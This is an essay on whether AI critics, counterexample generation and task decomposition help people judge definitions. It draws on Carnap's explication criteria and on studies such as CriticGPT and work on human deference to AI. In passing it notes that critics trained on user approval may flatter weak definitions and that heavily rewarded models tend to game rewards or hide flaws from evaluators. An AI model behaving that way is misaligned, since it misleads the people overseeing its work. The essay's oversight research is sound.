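# AI critics, test cases and decomposition as help for people who judge definitions

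## What makes a definition good, and why judging one is hard

A definition of a concept states what falls under it. Philosophers usually write one as a list of conditions that are each necessary (nothing falls under the concept without meeting them) and together sufficient (anything that meets them all falls under it). A familiar example is the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief. On that account, someone knows that the train leaves at noon if she believes it, has good reason to believe it, and is right. Outside philosophy, astronomers have a definition of this sort for "planet", economists have several for "poverty", and school districts have one for "tardy". In each case, somebody proposes the definition and somebody else has to decide whether to accept it.

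Language models can draft a plausible definition of almost anything in seconds, so the slow part is judging whether the definition is good. Researchers have suggested using AI to help people judge definitions too. How much it could help depends on what the judge has to find out, which varies with what the definition is for.

### Three aims

One aim of a definition is to capture a concept as people already use it. Philosophers call this conceptual analysis. In *What Are We Talking About?* (2005), Sally Haslanger describes the usual procedure. To analyze a concept such as knowledge, the analyst consults intuitions about particular cases and general principles until the two fit together. She also gives an example from a school district that counts as tardy any student who reaches homeroom after the 8:25 bell. Sophia arrives two minutes after the bell, while the other children are still hanging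 up their coats, and her teacher insists that she wasn't tardy. If the teacher speaks for ordinary usage, Sophia is a counterexample to the district's definition. A counterexample is a case that a definition wrongly includes, as here, or wrongly excludes.

Explication has a different aim. The term comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted philosophy to be as precise as the sciences. He described explication as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, gives "planet" as an example. Astronomers had found many rocky and icy bodies with sizes and orbits much like Pluto's, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto. Nobody could say whether Eris was a tenth planet, because the everyday concept had no accepted definition.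 In 2006 the astronomers wrote one that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Excluding Pluto would be a blunder in an analysis of what people had meant by "planet" until then, but in an explication it is a drawback that the astronomers could choose to accept.

The last aim is to change a concept so that it serves some social or practical purpose better, which Haslanger calls ameliorative work. At the school, people doing this work would ask why anyone marks students tardy, and which definition would best serve any legitimate purpose they found. Haslanger's main application is in *Gender and Race* (2000), where she wants accounts of gender and race that will be useful in fighting injustice. She defines women and men by their positions in a social hierarchy. Under these definitions, a person can be a woman without having a female body, and a fully just society would have no women or men. Both consequences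 would seem to refute the definitions if they were meant to capture ordinary usage. Haslanger accepts them because she is interested in "how we might usefully revise what we mean".

The objection "that isn't what the word means" can be decisive against a conceptual analysis, but it has only moderate force against an explication and almost none against an ameliorative proposal. A judge therefore needs to know a definition's aim to decide how much a counterexample counts. The wording rarely reveals that aim, and the proposer is not always sure of it either. Haslanger admits that the projects are hard to separate, because ordinary concepts are so vague that it is often unclear when explaining a concept has turned into revising it, or when revising it has turned into talking about something else.

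P.F. Strawson raised that last worry against explication in 1963, objecting that giving an exact scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one merely changes the subject. Pinder reads the complaint as more careful than it sounds, because everyday concepts serve many purposes and scientific ones serve few, so the replacement may never address the original puzzle. For example, a thermometer reading doesn't settle whether an object that feels warm to one person and cold to another is really warm. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, that many such puzzles arise from the looseness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states the problem exactly. Both men could be right about different concepts, so the judge has to decide which kind of concept is being defined.

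### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap gave the fullest account of a good explication in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He named four requirements, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, quote and discuss:

1. Similarity: in most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one.
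2. Exactness: explicit rules fix the use of the new concept and connect it to a system of other concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: the new concept supports many general statements, such as empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems.
4. Simplicity: the rules for using the concept are simple, and so are the laws that contain it.

His own example replaces "warmer", as things feel to us, with temperature. Things that feel warmer mostly do have a higher temperature. Thermometers fix how to apply the new concept, it figures in the ideal gas law, and both the rules for applying it and the laws that use it are short. All four requirements are matters of degree. Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that an explication is adequate when it meets each of them well enough for the theory that will use it. Several rival explications of one concept may all be adequate,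 so there is no single correct one for the judge to recognise.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck class exactness and simplicity as "purely internal criteria", and a judge can mostly check them by reading the definition. Another of Carnap's examples is the everyday concept *fish*, which biologists had replaced for their own purposes with a concept he calls *piscis*. Brun simplifies it to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Anyone can see that this phrase is short and that its terms are less vague than "fish". But "purely" is slightly too strong, because the phrase is exact only for a reader who knows how zoologists use "vertebrate", and the definition doesn't show how simple the laws are.

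To assess similarity, a judge has to look for cases outside the definition. The standard case is whales, which people used to call fish, but *piscis* excludes them. Carnap did not count this departure from usage as an objection because it turned out to help biology. Brun's simplified wording, however, makes a sea turtle a fish, since it is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water, and no obvious gain for biology makes up for that. Both cases depart from usage, and the judge has to know what zoologists want the concept for to tell which departure is harmful.

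Concepts can also be similar in ways that test cases don't capture. Pinder, following Brun, notes that a philosopher might explicate *proposition* as a set of possible worlds while believing that no proposition is literally such a set. The old and new concepts then share no instances, but the new one is similar in the relevant sense if it can do the theoretical work that the old one did. A judge using a long list of test cases would reject it immediately, perhaps wrongly.

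Fruitfulness is the hardest criterion to judge by reading a definition, since it depends on laws and theorems that people may not have stated yet. On the common reading of Carnap, it also matters most. Pinder reports Jonah Schupbach's proposal that the ranking of the criteria should depend on the purpose. On his view, someone improving concepts for a science should put fruitfulness first and keep as much similarity as it allows, while someone clarifying an unclear concept should put similarity first and seek as much fruitfulness as it allows. Two competent judges could therefore agree on how a definition scores on all four criteria and still disagree about whether to accept it.

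Carnap's own book shows how a skilled author can miss a fault in definitions that are short and exact. The case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, concerns what scientists mean when they say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) for its probability given that evidence. There are two natural ways to make "E confirms H" exact:

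- Absolute confirmation: P(H | E) is greater than some fixed threshold, such as 0.9.
- Incremental confirmation: P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

A hypothesis can easily be confirmed in the incremental sense but not the absolute one, or the reverse. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.20 confirms it incrementally but leaves it far below the threshold for absolute confirmation, while evidence that lowers another's from 0.99 to 0.95 counts against it but leaves it confirmed in the absolute sense. In the preface to the second edition, Carnap conceded that parts of the first had failed to distinguish the two senses.

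Conflating incremental and absolute confirmation can lead to absurd results. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that some plausible principles about confirmation jointly imply that every statement confirms every other. One way to derive this takes two steps, starting with any two unrelated statements, E and H. First, the joint claim "E and H" entails E, and a claim becomes more probable when something it entails turns out true, so E confirms "E and H". Second, whatever confirms "E and H" should also confirm H alone, because H is never less probable than the conjunction that contains it. So E confirms H. The first step is sound for incremental confirmation (as long as E was not already certain and the joint claim was possible), and the second is sound for absolute confirmation, but neither notion supports both steps. A judge could therefore have good reason to approve each principle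 separately and still end up with a concept that makes scientific evidence meaningless.

### Finding an answer and checking one

The generation–verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and telling whether a given answer is good. For factorisation the gap is wide, and checking is the easier task. A person with pencil and paper who is asked to split 8,051 into two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it might try one prime after another and fail twenty-two times before reaching 83. Checking that 83 times 97 is the answer takes one multiplication.

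No quick check like the multiplication can show that a definition is good, though a bad case may show that it isn't. If a capable model writes the definition and a person has only an afternoon to assess it, judging it may well be harder than writing it, and the model may be able to write definitions whose faults the person cannot see. An aid narrows this gap when it brings the person's judging closer to what the model can do.

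The question has become practical in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Many in the field hope to hand much of its research over to AI, and someone must then judge the results. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some areas they track a number, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what he calls normal science they rely on experiments and, in mathematics, on proofs. They have neither in conceptual research, where "you think about it, you argue, you come to a view", and the process ends there. His typical examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

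Carlsmith says conceptual research is "defined by the methods available for evaluating it", not by how much thought the work took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check it through predictions and mathematics. Research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense to the extent that someone has to evaluate it before any test is possible. The gas law now supports the concept of temperature, but someone asked to adopt the concept before physicists had any such law would have had to rely mostly on argument. Much work on definitions must also be judged this way at first, and Carlsmith's list of conceptual alignment research includes attempts to formalise the notion of an agent.

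Carlsmith thinks people are worse at evaluating conceptual research than at checking an experiment or a proof. He points to the historical record, in which disagreement has been more widespread and stubborn in philosophy, politics and ethics than in the empirical sciences. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that poor evaluation causes the disagreement. Philosophers might disagree because their questions are harder, or because people care more about the answers. Carlsmith also notes that philosophers agree fairly well about which work is good, even when they reject its conclusions. He is unsure whether conceptual research will prove harder to automate in practice, partly because it doesn't require waiting for experiments.

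Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is close to judging definitions. They argue that researchers have to study stand-ins such as honesty, because they cannot safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see how it behaves. Measuring honesty requires an account of what it is, and a mistake in that account carries over into every measurement. A panel of judges will do better than one judge if their errors are random, but if they share a blind spot, their agreement will look like confirmation even when they are wrong.

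Three kinds of AI help might make definitions easier to judge. A critic is a model that writes criticisms of a proposed answer for a person to read. In adversarial case generation, a model searches for cases that a definition sorts wrongly, such as the sea turtle under Brun's simplified wording. Decomposition splits one judgement into smaller claims, or subclaims, that people or models can check separately.

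Carlsmith lists decomposition as one way to strengthen human evaluation, along with debate, in which AIs argue over a question in front of a human judge. He calls it an open question how far such methods go. He suspects that a large team of average online gig workers could not evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the task cut into many small parts and AIs debating the relevant points. He thinks alignment research at the level of the best human experts is substantially easier to judge than work far beyond that level.

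## The argument that AI help makes judging easier

People often fail to find a mistake themselves but recognise it once someone points it out. The alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of code. A large program may contain many subtle bugs, and programmers are not good at finding them. But if a model identifies the line that fails and the input that triggers the failure, a programmer only has to look at that line and try that input. Leike wants to use the same kind of help on harder work, including alignment research.

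For definitions, the argument needs four premises:

1. A bad definition has a defect that someone can state briefly.
2. A model can find the defect and state it.
3. A person can tell a sound criticism from an unsound one more reliably than she can judge the definition unaided.
4. When the model finds no sound criticism, that is good evidence that the definition is adequate.

If the first three premises are true, a judge with a critic will reject more bad definitions. The fourth must also be true if she is to rely on the critic when accepting a definition.

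### Finding and recognising a defect

Suppose someone defines a lie as a false statement. The definition fails because a woman whose watch has stopped may tell a stranger the wrong time without lying. That defect takes one sentence to state, and subtler ones can be explained almost as briefly. Carnap missed his own confusion of two senses of "confirms" in the first edition of his book, though it takes only a sentence or two to explain. If most defects are like these, judging a definition is hard mainly because the judge has to search for the defect, and a model can do much of the searching for her.

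A short criticism can still be useless to a judge, though. "This concept will never support an interesting law" may be true of a definition that sorts every case correctly, but a judge who reads it today can't check it. Premise 1 therefore has to be about statable defects, which are faults that a judge can see now from a short criticism or a single case. Other defects are holistic, meaning that they lie in the definition as a whole, or in its fit with other concepts and purposes, and can't be seen in any single clause or case. Leike accepts a similar limit for alignment research. The first kind of help he describes would give people research without any flaws that they could confirm if someone pointed them out, but the research could still have other flaws.

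The strongest argument for premise 2 is that criticizing a definition is easier than writing one, because the author has to get every case right and the critic only has to find one that is wrong. A person might think of a dozen test cases in an afternoon, while a model can produce thousands. The judge can also run the model several times with different instructions, for example to look for things the definition wrongly includes, then things it wrongly excludes, then terms as vague as the one being defined. For a well-known concept, the model's training data probably includes many of the objections philosophers have published.

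But a model may also overlook a fault that is easy to state. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an example from neuroscience in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his LessWrong posts. He wanted to know how long neurons take to reabsorb the chemicals they release as signals, and some sources gave a figure of about a millisecond. As far as he could tell, researchers had measured how long the chemical took to clear from the gap between two neurons and had assumed that it cleared mainly by reabsorption. But the chemical could have left the gap in some other way. Wentworth says that when he asks a language model to summarise a paper, he expects it to repeat the authors' account of what they measured, including any misunderstanding.

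That is one user's impression, and newer models may do better. Still, a critic could fail on definitions in the same way, by accepting the proposer's description of what the definition captures. The risk is probably greatest when the same model, or one with similar training, wrote the definition. If developers train a critic by rewarding responses that users like, it may also learn to praise a weak definition instead of criticizing it.

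Other tasks besides factorisation are easier to check than to do, which seems to support premise 3. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. Leike adds that people can choose a smartphone they could never have built. He also thinks research must be easier to evaluate than to produce, because otherwise a researcher could not explain a good idea to colleagues, who would have to wait until they had it themselves.

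These examples compare evaluating something with producing it, whereas premise 3 compares evaluating a definition with the help of a criticism and evaluating it without one. A person might be much better at judging definitions than at writing them and still get nothing from a critic, because she can't tell which of its criticisms are sound. The better reason to believe premise 3 is that a criticism narrows the question. The judge can ask whether the woman with the stopped watch was lying, rather than whether "a lie is a false statement" is right about everything anybody could say.

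Sometimes the narrower question is just as hard. Suppose the proposer changes the definition to "a lie is a false statement made in order to deceive", and the critic offers a new case. Ana believes the shop is shut, but she tells Ben it is open because she wants to waste his afternoon. The shop is in fact open, so what she said was true. Under the new definition, Ana did not lie. Some people will call this a counterexample, while others will say that she tried to lie and failed. The critic's case shows where people disagree, but the judge still has to decide who is right.

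Even when everyone agrees about a case, the judge has to decide how much it matters. A critic would be correct to point out that Carnap's *piscis* excludes whales, but a judge who rejected the concept for that reason would be making a mistake she might have avoided without the critic. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says more generally that on fuzzy tasks "human approval does not indicate correctness". If that is equally true of criticisms, a critic just gives people one more thing to misjudge. That conclusion seems too pessimistic about the stopped watch, where almost everyone would get the answer right. It is more plausible when the criticism is a long argument that two conditions in a definition conflict.

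When a criticism is hard to check, Leike suggests using more assistants. For instance, a person might need a complicated test to confirm a bug, and then a second model to look for mistakes in the test. He imagines building this up in levels, where people first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate themselves, then use it to evaluate harder tasks and train a better assistant on those, and so on. Each level depends on the one below, and Leike says knowing when to trust an assistant is still an open problem.

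### Why rejecting is easier than accepting

A definition is a claim about every possible case. If we define a lie as a false statement, we claim that every false statement is a lie and every lie is false. One counterexample refutes the definition, but nobody can prove it by listing cases where it holds, because there are always more cases, including ones nobody has thought of.

Brun's simplified wording of *piscis*, "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", correctly includes trout, herring, cod, eels and thousands of other fish, but it also wrongly includes sea turtles. A judge who tested only fish might become quite confident in the definition without finding this mistake. She would learn more from a short list of awkward animals, such as turtles, frogs and whales, than from any number of ordinary fish. Well-chosen cases can therefore give her good evidence for a definition, but they can't prove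 it.

If an AI critic produces a counterexample to a definition, the judge can examine the case herself without needing to know how the model found it or whether the model is generally reliable. If the critic reports that it found nothing wrong, she has nothing to examine and has to rely on the quality of its search. Decomposition has a similar weakness. One false subclaim can be enough to reject a definition, but even when all the subclaims are true, they justify accepting it only if together they cover everything that matters.

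AI aids should therefore help people more with rejecting definitions than with accepting them. The difference is smaller for an explication, because it may still be acceptable despite a few counterexamples. But accepting an explication is no easier, since a list of cases it sorts correctly doesn't show that it will be fruitful.

### When the critic finds nothing

Premise 4 can still be true without proof. If you look around a room and see no piano, you have excellent evidence that there isn't one, but much weaker evidence that there is no needle. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it was there. Suppose a critic has found the defect in nine out of ten definitions that experts already knew to be bad. When it finds nothing wrong with a new definition of the same kind, the judge has a fairly good reason to trust that definition.

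Wentworth doubts that anyone can know how good the search was. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, he considers an AI trained to produce conceptual insights that people can check, and asks how he could verify that it isn't "missing lots of things all the time". He can usually check a model's claim that a paper lacks some key idea, but if the model finds nothing wrong with the paper, he can't check that nothing is missing. This is a problem even if the AI is honest, because an honest critic with a blind spot would give the same report.

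Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on alignment, replied that one might hope that enough training in raising useful considerations would get the model to cover everything well enough. Wentworth answered that "hope" was a good word, because the plan rests on an assumption nobody can verify. He added that in practice, heavy training by reward tends to teach models to game the reward.

Greenblatt also proposed two lower standards. One is that the model raises every consideration it knows well, and the other is that it is not much worse than human researchers at raising the important ones. People could at least partly test the second by giving the same definitions to the model and to a group of experts and comparing their criticisms. A critic that passed would be worth using, since most people judging a definition can't call on a group of experts. But experts miss things too, so the critic could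 still miss a serious fault.

Carlsmith himself replied that the problem may not be specific to alignment. He thinks that if the AI isn't deliberately withholding its insights, getting good ones from it is reasonably similar to getting good suggestions in other fields. His example is asking for a new model architecture and then testing whether it makes training more efficient.

This is a fair answer to someone who thinks AI will be much worse at alignment research than at other research, but it is less reassuring about definitions. An engineer who gets one architecture that works has succeeded, even if the AI missed ten better ones. But if an AI critic finds nine faults in a definition and misses a tenth, the person checking it may fix the nine and adopt a definition that is still bad.

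### A model with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers can show how much these gaps matter. Of 100 proposed definitions, 60 are defective and 40 are good. Without help, a judge catches 60% of the statable defects and wrongly rejects 10% of the good definitions. With a critic, she catches 90% of the statable defects but wrongly rejects 15% of the good definitions, because she believes some unsound criticisms.

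First suppose that every defect is statable. The unaided judge misses 40% of the 60 bad definitions, so she accepts 24 of them, along with 36 of the 40 good ones. Of the definitions she accepts, 24/(24 + 36), or 40%, are defective. With the critic, she accepts 6 bad definitions and 34 good ones, and the defective share falls to 6/(6 + 34), or 15%.

Now suppose a third of the defects are holistic, and she never catches those, with or without help. Then 40 bad definitions have statable defects and 20 have holistic ones. Unaided, she accepts 16 of the 40 and all of the 20. That is 36 bad definitions alongside 36 good ones, so half of what she accepts is defective. With the critic, she accepts 4 of the 40 and all of the 20. That is 24 bad definitions alongside 34 good ones, so about 41% of what she accepts (24/58) is defective.

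Even a perfect critic would not solve the problem. If the judge used it to catch every statable defect and never rejected a good definition, she would still accept the 20 definitions with holistic defects along with the 40 good ones, so 33% of the definitions she accepted would be defective.

| Defects | Judge | Bad definitions accepted | Good definitions accepted | Share of accepted definitions that are bad |
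|---|---|---|---|---|
| All statable | Unaided | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| All statable | With critic | 6 | 34 | 15% |
| One third holistic | Unaided | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| One third holistic | With critic | 24 | 34 | 41% |
| One third holistic | With perfect critic | 20 | 40 | 33% |

Her rejections look much more reliable than her acceptances. When a third of the defects are holistic, the unaided judge rejects 28 definitions, of which 24 are bad. With the ordinary critic she rejects 42, of which 36 are bad. About 86% of her rejections are correct in both cases, so the critic helps her reject 50% more definitions with the same accuracy. But about four in ten of the definitions she accepts are still bad.

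The judge could also become overconfident, even as the critic improves her judgements. Suppose a third of the defects are holistic, but she believes they are all statable. If she accepted a definition after using the critic, she would think it had a 15% chance of being defective, when the real chance was 41%.

The results also depend on how often unsound criticisms persuade her. Suppose they lead her to reject half of the good definitions instead of 15%. If every defect is statable, she accepts 6 bad definitions and 20 good ones, so 23% of what she accepts is bad. That is still better than the 40% when she judged alone, but she has rejected 20 good definitions. If a third of the defects are holistic, she accepts 24 bad definitions and 20 good ones, so about 55% of what she accepts is bad, which is worse than judging without a critic.

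Researchers could replace some of the invented numbers with measured ones. Leike describes a method in which a person or a model adds a subtle flaw to a real answer. Evaluators then see either the original or the altered version, without being told which, and some of them get AI help. The experimenters count how often each group finds the flaw. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that evaluators might notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out.

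A study like this on definitions could estimate how many statable defects people catch and how many good definitions they wrongly reject, with and without a critic. It would be much less useful for estimating how many defects are holistic, because the flaws experimenters know how to plant will mostly be ones somebody can state. Leike sees a similar difficulty in his own plan. An AI might learn to write alignment proposals that look good but have a fundamental flaw that people would struggle to find. He asks how anyone would know whether people could confirm the flaws in a particular proposal, and he calls this one of the core difficulties.

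## Critique models and the people who use them

Researchers at OpenAI, including Leike, trained models to critique summaries and code, and measured whether people found more mistakes with their help. Other researchers have since given people different kinds of AI help on questions about law, surgery, translation and AI safety. Nobody in these studies was judging a definition, so how far the results apply depends on how similar that task is to the ones studied.

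### How to train a critic

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained a critic called CriticGPT to review Python code. They started from a GPT-4 model and worked in five steps:

1. Programmers took code that ChatGPT had written, added subtle bugs to it, and wrote an explanation of each bug.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code.
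3. The same programmers compared the critiques. They rated whether each one caught the planted bug, whether it left out anything serious, whether it invented problems or quibbled, and how good it was overall.
4. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
5. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model would score highly.

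The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed less when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and the researchers got worse critics from those ratings. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the researchers asked the programmers to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries.

In one example, a user wanted a function to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT flagged this as insecure because someone could give another folder a similar name. For instance, a file in "/safedir2" would pass the check. Like a definition that is too broad, the code includes something it should exclude. A programmer can confirm the criticism by running the code on that path.

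CriticGPT's final critique comes from a search over 28 samples, which picks the critique with the highest total of its reward model score and a bonus for each passage of code it flags. A bigger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but contain more invented ones. Whoever sets up the critic therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra bug. A critic for definitions would involve the same tradeoff between letting bad definitions through and giving the judge unsound reasons to reject good ones.

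### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an earlier critic by a simpler method. People wrote critiques of summaries, and the model learned to imitate them. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One story is about a quiet king, and its last words reveal that he lives in the video game Minecraft. One summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned Minecraft.

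To test the critic, the researchers gave people passages with summaries and asked them to write down as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone. Others saw eight critiques from the model, minus duplicates, which they could copy, edit or ignore. The model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, sometimes deliberately hiding a flaw.

People who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. Their average rating was also lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but reports of serious flaws also rose. They copied most of their criticisms from the model and edited only 15% of those.

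These figures don't show that people were judging better, since they might have been copying bad criticisms. The hidden flaws are a better test, because the people who wrote those summaries knew what was wrong with them. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% with the critic. The summary writers also checked the other criticisms, and accepted 73% of those from people working alone and 71% of those from people with the critic as valid. The critic apparently didn't make people much less careful. But people with the critic wrote more criticisms at about the same accuracy, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

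The gain is smaller than in the invented example of the 100 definitions, where a critic raised the judge's catch rate for statable defects from 60% to 90%. Suppose instead that all the defects are statable and she catches 27% of them alone and 45% with the critic, while still wrongly rejecting good definitions at the invented rates. Alone, she accepts 44 bad definitions and 36 good ones, so 55% of what she accepts is bad. With the critic, she accepts 33 bad ones and 34 good ones, and the share falls only to 49%. The real benefit could be larger, since people had hidden these flaws on purpose and the model was weak by today's standards. Its critiques were less helpful than human-written ones.

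Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model could detect flaws that it failed to put into words. They compared three ways of getting a summary from it:

- Generate: take a single summary from the model.
- Discriminate: have the model write two summaries, and keep the one that it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- Critique: have the model write two summaries and criticise both. A person decides how serious the valid criticisms are, and the summary with the less serious ones wins.

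Discriminating gave better summaries than critiquing, so the model's ratings contain information that its written criticisms don't give the person. Larger models did not close this gap. Discriminating also did better than critiquing on a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

A model may give a definition a low rating without producing any good criticism of it. The judge shouldn't reject the definition because of the rating alone. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might be responding to something like the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor. But the low rating could also reflect a real fault that the model can't express, so it would give the judge a reason to keep looking even when the critic reports no faults.

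### Finding bugs in code

By 2024, CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the paid contractors it was meant to help, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the Python libraries involved. The researchers believe some people could beat the critic, but these contractors were typical of the ones OpenAI relied on.

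CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. To see whether people could correct for this, the researchers had contractors start from its critique and change whatever they liked. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer invented ones. The reviews were also more thorough than those by contractors without help.

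This is the best evidence here for premise 3, that people can tell sound criticisms from unsound ones. The contractors helped more by rejecting bad criticisms than by finding bugs. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, which makes a false claim about a bug much easier to expose. The researchers measured the quality of the written reviews but did not test whether the reviews would help someone make a better decision about using the code.

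CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Most of those answers had nothing to do with code, so some of what the critic learned must have carried over to other tasks. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a critic on definitions, although people can often check an answer against known facts, which they can't do with a definition.

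### Deferring to the AI

A person judging a definition written by a capable model may start out expecting it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how well people evaluate a model's answers in that situation. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Some of the help they tested had a similar purpose to critiques, though none of it included critiques.

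In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two options each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language, and the researchers chose them to be hard for people without special training. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read an argument for each option before the conversation. One argument opposed the model's answer, so it worked somewhat like a critique.

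Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they could have scored 75% by copying GPT-3.5's original answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the arguments made no statistically significant difference to how much people improved. The result most relevant to critics is that people who had read both arguments did better when GPT-3.5 was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

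The second study gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up to check its answer. People with the list scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI answer also scored 73%.

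The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group who got a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some of the claims in GPT-4's explanation and became more confident in its conclusion. In one question, for example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed by a single word. GPT-4's explanation included the claim that both began with a phrase meaning "At the funeral, I". Looking up that phrase would confirm the claim but wouldn't help anyone decide which translation was better.

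A judge could make the same mistake with "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". She might look up how zoologists use "vertebrate", find that it is used correctly here, and become more confident in the whole definition without thinking of sea turtles. A good critic would tell her to consider them, but experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. Bad advice, as well as bias, may therefore explain the result.

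In an earlier, more encouraging study, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. People can do better this way than they or the model would alone, without evaluating the model's reasoning.

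The reanalysis is not conclusive. People may have had longer conversations about harder questions, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for the gains on reading comprehension. But if they are right, the advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know. It might last longer for some definitions. For example, a head teacher may know why her school records who is tardy, while a model has only the rule.

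Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected much more data for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people. Some people worked alone, while others saw three possible answers from an AI, with reasons for each, or worked through a version of the task that the AI had divided into parts and partly filled in.

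| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Change when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Task divided into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

People with help agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Dividing the task raised overall accuracy slightly, even though people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. When people saw a list of three possible answers and the AI's first choice was wrong, the correct answer was sometimes on the list, but they rarely picked it. On unsafe detailed plans, people were right 89.7% of the time working alone, 84.9% with the divided task and 81.2% with the possible answers.

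Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the difference. If it did, people who judge AI-written definitions could become more accurate overall but worse at catching bad definitions, which is their main job.

But the people in this study saw reasons to believe the AI's answers, whereas a critic gives reasons to doubt them. Someone who relies too much on a critic is more likely to reject a good definition because of an unsound criticism than to accept a bad one. If the same model writes both the definition and the critique, someone who relies too much on it could make either mistake.

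### Checking what the critic says

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what determines whether a judge benefits from a critic, using AI models as judges instead of people. They asked whether a weak judge's verdicts could serve as rewards for training a stronger model. Mistaken approvals are especially harmful in such training because they reward the model for wrong answers.

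In each trial, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the version with a critic, the judge also saw the critic's arguments for or against the solution. The researchers tested five pairs of strong and weak models and scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

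With three of the pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. The judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

When the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge worked through the critic's claims for itself. Otherwise, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

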